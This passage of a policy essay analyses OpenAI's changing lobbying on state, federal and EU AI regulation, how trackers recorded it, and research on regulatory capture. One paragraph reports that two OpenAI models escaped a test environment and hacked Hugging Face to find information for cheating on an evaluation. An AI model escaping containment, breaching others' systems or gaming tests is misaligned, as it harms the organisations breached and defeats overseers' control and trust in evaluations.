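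Some coverage treats the group as an arm of the company. Axios headlined its article on the group's early wins *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), although the article lists Brockman, not OpenAI, among the main funders. Three weeks before the New York primary, OpenAI responded to questions about the group by writing that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI." It said that it had given nothing to any super PAC or candidate, that the Brockmans were acting in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed the group nor had any view into its operations.

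That denial is specific and consistent with the reports on the group's funders. Brockman's donations are good evidence of what OpenAI's president wants from politicians, but weaker evidence of what the company wants. They still make the company's position harder to interpret, because by September OpenAI was listing the RAISE Act among the laws it had supported, after Brockman had helped pay for the campaign against the law's sponsor.

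### Support for stricter rules in 2026

On the other side, in May 2026 OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill, SB 315, that would require independent audits of frontier developers, which the California and New York laws do not. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that had fought OpenAI over state legislation, said he would have expected the company to push for a version without audits. He said OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken SB 1047 and SB 53 and had watered down New York's law, but its position in Illinois looked to him like "a deliberate reset".

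Lehane called the plan "reverse federalism", in which large states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised the Illinois audits but warned states against "policy creep" and against highly technical reviews that he thought belonged with federal experts. Politico noted that the state laws OpenAI favoured added little new liability for catastrophic harm. The blogger jeanne-s writes that OpenAI also supported a 2026 state bill, SB 3444, designed to shield AI developers from liability if their systems cause critical harm. So OpenAI had accepted outside inspection but still resisted greater exposure to lawsuits.

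In July, two OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident, but the company did so voluntarily. A month later, it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that under the proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

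Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that such rules could become a "moat" by raising costs for smaller developers. He added that the protections might be needed anyway. OpenAI (2025) had itself warned that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". The objection is weak for now because SB 53's main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. It would become stronger if lawmakers lowered that threshold.

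On 9 September OpenAI called for national rules that would bind it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory requirements based on capabilities, including common testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. Developers would have to monitor for misaligned behaviour and show that their safeguards worked. If a model broke into another organisation's systems during development, the developer would have to tell the victim promptly in writing. The rules would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, not to start-ups.

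*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists compulsory alignment tests before deployment among the demands. Lehane presented that test as something OpenAI had introduced for its own model Astra, and did not ask Congress to require it of everyone. On monitoring, though, OpenAI was now asking for a law that would make its own practice a minimum for all frontier developers, which is what Leufer had accused it of refusing.

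### A change of view or of venue

Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) treats the September announcement as a reversal. Lehane has given two explanations for the shift. In May he told Politico that state laws would "create the standards that we originally called for at the federal level", which suggests that OpenAI still wanted the same standards but was now seeking them through the states. In September he described a change of view, writing that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the California bills in the past and had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities".

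Venue cannot fully explain the differences in OpenAI's positions. The company proposed a voluntary partnership to the federal government in March 2025, then mandatory rules in September 2026. In California, it first proposed a way around SB 53 and later asked the state to strengthen the law. OpenAI still wants a single national standard, but it has changed what it wants that standard to include.

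jeanne-s argues that "wait for better regulation" is an unfalsifiable position, since "every concrete proposal is the wrong one". That was a fair description of OpenAI's conduct in 2024 and 2025. The Illinois endorsement is a counterexample, and a better one than OpenAI's support for four more California bills in September, which the legislature had already passed. It came while lawmakers were still working on the Illinois bill, and two months before the Hugging Face hack gave OpenAI an embarrassing reason to ask for stricter rules.

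## What governance practitioners concluded about reading company positions

### A disagreement about private lobbying

In *Questions for labs*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) published questions he had sent to AI companies about their safety practices. He ran AI Lab Watch, a website that scored companies on those practices. The only reply came from someone writing in a personal capacity, who answered none of the questions.

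None of the questions Stein-Perlman published concerned lobbying, so a commenter suggested some, beginning with what OpenAI had done about the EU AI Act. Stein-Perlman replied that regulation "isn't a one-dimensional thing that you're for or against", and that a company can sometimes fairly say different things in public and in private. He gave the example of a company that expects the Act to pass but thinks parts of it cause trouble without making anyone safer. It could support the Act's goals in public and try to fix those parts in private, which would technically be lobbying to weaken the law.

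He later added two notes to that reply, both under *Questions for labs*. In the first he called his comment misleading and said it would be good for companies to speak publicly about their lobbying and the regulation they recommend. In the second he cited TIME's article, along with *Byte by byte* and unspecified "background information", and said he now believed that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta had privately lobbied to make the Act worse, especially by opposing rules for foundation models. He considered this inconsistent with what OpenAI and Altman had said in public.

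Stein-Perlman did not withdraw his general point, which is good but depends on whether the parts a company wants to fix do nothing for safety. He did not check this against the white paper. OpenAI's objection to the misuse clause is sound, but its request to drop the entry on human-seeming text is harder to defend as a fix. The charge about foundation models is the weakest against OpenAI, at least on the published documents, because the white paper predates that category and OpenAI later supported it.

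The commenter answered that a gap between public and private advocacy does not automatically make a company bad. But they thought dealing with governments was one of the most credible ways for a company to show its commitment to safety, so its lobbying and policy proposals deserved investigation. They would call a company with a better effect on government more responsible than one with slightly better internal governance.

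### Keeping track of what companies want

AI Impacts (2023) published a collection of company statements two weeks after TIME's article, and a later version, *AI labs statements on governance* (2023), covered three labs. Both gathered public statements by companies and their leaders, so neither would have turned up the white paper. In June 2024 a page called "Companies' policy advocacy" succeeded the second collection.

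By September 2025 Stein-Perlman was using public information to compare companies' positions law by law, from the EU AI Act to SB 53. He also wrote that he had the impression companies were even more opposed to regulation in private than in public.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, made a similar comparison in July 2025. Its table covered seven companies' positions on the EU AI Act, US state laws and preemption. The institute published an updated edition, *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), that November.

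The two trackers sometimes classified the same evidence differently. In its November edition, the institute recorded "no public stance" for OpenAI on SB 53 and filed the company's letter to Governor Newsom under preemption. Stein-Perlman counted the letter as opposition to the bill. Either choice is defensible because the letter never mentions SB 53, but anyone who checked only the institute's SB 53 entry would have missed the letter.

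Blank entries are also easy to misread. In July the institute found no public information on Anthropic's position on the EU AI Act, and in November it shortened this to "N/A". A lack of public information is weak evidence that a company stayed out of the debate. OpenAI's white paper would also have been missing from a table like this before June 2023.

### How one entry went wrong

The Future of Life Institute's July entry on OpenAI and the EU contains several errors. According to the entry, OpenAI argued in its 2023 lobbying that foundation models "like GPT-4" should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for specific uses, and it also lobbied for transparency rules to start later and for developers of general-purpose models to face less liability.

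OpenAI sent the white paper in September 2022 and wrote about GPT-3 in it. It proposed relying on the Act's existing transparency article and did not ask for a delay to transparency rules or for limits on liability. The institute attributed those two requests to OpenAI without giving a source, and neither the white paper nor Perrigo's article supports them. The November edition drops both requests but keeps the incorrect "2023" and "GPT-4".

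The attribution of the argument about adapting models seems to have shifted as it was retold. Perrigo attributed the argument to Microsoft and Google and wrote that OpenAI's position brought the company into line with them. The institute also cited an article in The Verge. A copy of it on The Verge Today credits the argument to OpenAI and adds that Google and Microsoft had made it too. OpenAI's own proposal, a conditional exemption, was narrower.

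Getting the year wrong places the private lobbying in the same months as Altman's Senate testimony, which makes OpenAI look more two-faced than the documents do. Altman did raise an objection concerning GPT-4 in 2023, but he made it publicly, to reporters in London.

### Research on industry influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 anonymous interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked which policy outcomes would amount to regulatory capture in the United States, then showed interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

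Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and companies' control of information in 9. Most interviewees worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, which is often the focus of public debate about capture. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy.

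The interviewees disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for regulation. One thought that some companies sincerely wanted to protect public safety. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, which would require little change from them and force competitors to catch up. Leufer had criticised OpenAI for opposing that kind of law. A company can therefore look irresponsible for opposing such a law and self-interested for supporting it, so its motive is a poor guide to whether the law is good.

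Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that produces policy against the public interest, so lobbying alone is not capture. They consider some industry participation desirable because it gives officials technical knowledge, and OpenAI's warning about the misuse clause is a plausible example. Their sample was small and not random, and they studied only harmful influence on US policy, so their counts cannot show how often company input helps or how industry influence works in Brussels.

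Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 public submissions from businesses, campaign groups, research institutes and others based in the EU. The submissions responded to a 2020 Commission consultation, held a year before the Commission proposed the Act. All types of respondent had concerns about AI and supported some mandatory requirements, but businesses were less worried and favoured laxer rules. The difference was larger in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

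Before OpenAI began lobbying the EU, it was already normal for companies to support regulation while wanting it to be lighter, so the public learns very little when a company says it favours regulation. The study can't test whether companies oppose regulation more strongly in private, because it used only their public submissions.

A team led by Trinity College Dublin produced the broadest mapping, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted 27 "capture mechanisms" into five categories and looked for them in 100 news articles, 25 from a collection researchers had compiled and 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the final AI Act negotiations. They found 249 instances. The most common justification for weakening rules, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles.

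Lobbying appeared in 40% of articles in the researchers' collection but only 3% of the Reuters sample. The researchers chose the first group partly because the articles concerned capture, so the Reuters figure is the better guide to ordinary news. It suggests that people who rely on news agencies seldom read about lobbying, however much of it goes on.

The total of 249 needs more caution. Two people labelled each article, and before discussing their differences they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by consensus. Birhane and colleagues also count any communication intended to influence decisions as a mechanism of capture, whether or not it has any effect. The white paper would therefore qualify, whereas under Wei and colleagues' definition it would qualify only if it had made the law worse for the public.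 Birhane and colleagues do not claim that the mechanisms they found caused any regulatory outcome.

Much of the apparent agreement among these sources about OpenAI's conduct in Europe goes back to the one set of documents behind Perrigo's article, so they provide less independent support for one another than they appear to. Wei and colleagues write that many companies that back regulation in public are much less supportive in private, but they cite Perrigo's article and one other report for this, not their interviews. Tallberg and colleagues cite Perrigo as evidence that businesses lobbied to reduce the Act's burden. Stein-Perlman and the Future of Life Institute also relied on him.

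### Treating AI labs as ordinary companies

*Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, published in Dominik Hermle's newsletter in July 2024, argues that if most businesses want lighter rules, perhaps we should expect the same of AI labs. Training the most capable models costs so much that developers depend on investors and on the companies that supply their computing power. Those backers need a return, so a lab that puts safety far ahead of profit will lose its funding to one that does not. A lab's policy staff will therefore oppose outside constraints or shape them to suit the company, even if everyone on the staff means well.

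The article advises treating this work as corporate lobbying. AI companies recruit from safety advocacy groups and stay close to them, so the companies' proposals face less suspicion than an oil or tobacco company's would. The article exempts technical safety research, since companies also want products that work reliably.

Leung (2019) had taken nearly the opposite view in a talk, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*. She argued that companies were better suited than governments to solve AI's collective action problems and had the right incentives to do so. The lobbying over the AI Act and SB 1047 makes that hard to accept as a general rule.

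Companies under similar commercial pressure have taken different positions on AI regulation. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while a trade group representing Google opposed it. In 2025 Anthropic also opposed federal preemption of state AI laws, while OpenAI, Google and Meta supported preemption. Profit could still explain Anthropic's choices, for example if they help it win customers who care about safety. But if the profit motive can explain both support and opposition, it does not predict what a particular company will do. It is a good reason to read a company's proposal sceptically, but it is not a substitute for reading the proposal.

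### Checks an outsider could have made

These writers' work and mistakes suggest several checks, though none of them produced a checklist. By using some of these checks, an outsider could have learned a good deal about OpenAI before TIME's article came out in June 2023.

One way to read a company's position is to compare its statements about the same provision. In May 2023, anyone could have compared Altman's Senate testimony with what he told reporters in London eight days later and seen that his support for regulation did not extend to the high-risk rules as drafted. The comparison would not have revealed the changes OpenAI wanted to the hiring and education entries, which it had requested only in private. The method also fails when a company avoids naming the provision or bill it has in mind, as OpenAI did in its letter to Newsom.

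Practitioners concluded that readers should note the dates of both a company's statement and the draft it refers to. Doing so would have added little before TIME published the white paper, because the public statements were only days apart, but afterwards it would have prevented the Future of Life Institute's error. The date on a document can also mislead, as the Commission's May 2023 stamp on the white paper shows.

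**Requesting official records** is the only one of these checks that could have uncovered the white paper. A successful request in the autumn of 2022 would have shown what OpenAI wanted before most people had heard of the company. But a request then might have been too early to find the document, if officials did not register it until the following May. An interviewee in the study by Wei and colleagues thought influence may matter most before a draft law exists, so a request should cover that period too.

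Public records do not capture all lobbying. Other interviewees described lobbying at dinners and social events, and the US Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress. Where there are no records, the only evidence is testimony, often anonymous, from people who were there, or an impression like Stein-Perlman's. Such evidence can justify further investigation but cannot establish what a company asked for.

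Trade groups are worth looking at because interviewees told Wei and colleagues that they generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI, and that larger companies may have more say in what the groups do. The industry associations' joint letter against the general-purpose proposals, available in late September 2022, was good evidence of what much of the software industry wanted. It would have been a misleading guide to OpenAI's position, because OpenAI was asking for less. A reader would also first have had to find out whether OpenAI belonged to any of the groups.

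Lobbyist counts reveal even less about a single company. Energy Daily, citing the consumer group Public Citizen, reported that more than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, worked on AI in 2025. The count reflects how much is at stake for the companies, but not what any of them requested.

Stein-Perlman's experience of asking companies directly is discouraging, although an Anthropic employee, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, later clarified two of that company's policies for him. OpenAI gave Perrigo a statement about its lobbying when he had the white paper. A company can ignore a general question about its lobbying more easily than one from a reporter who is about to publish the document.
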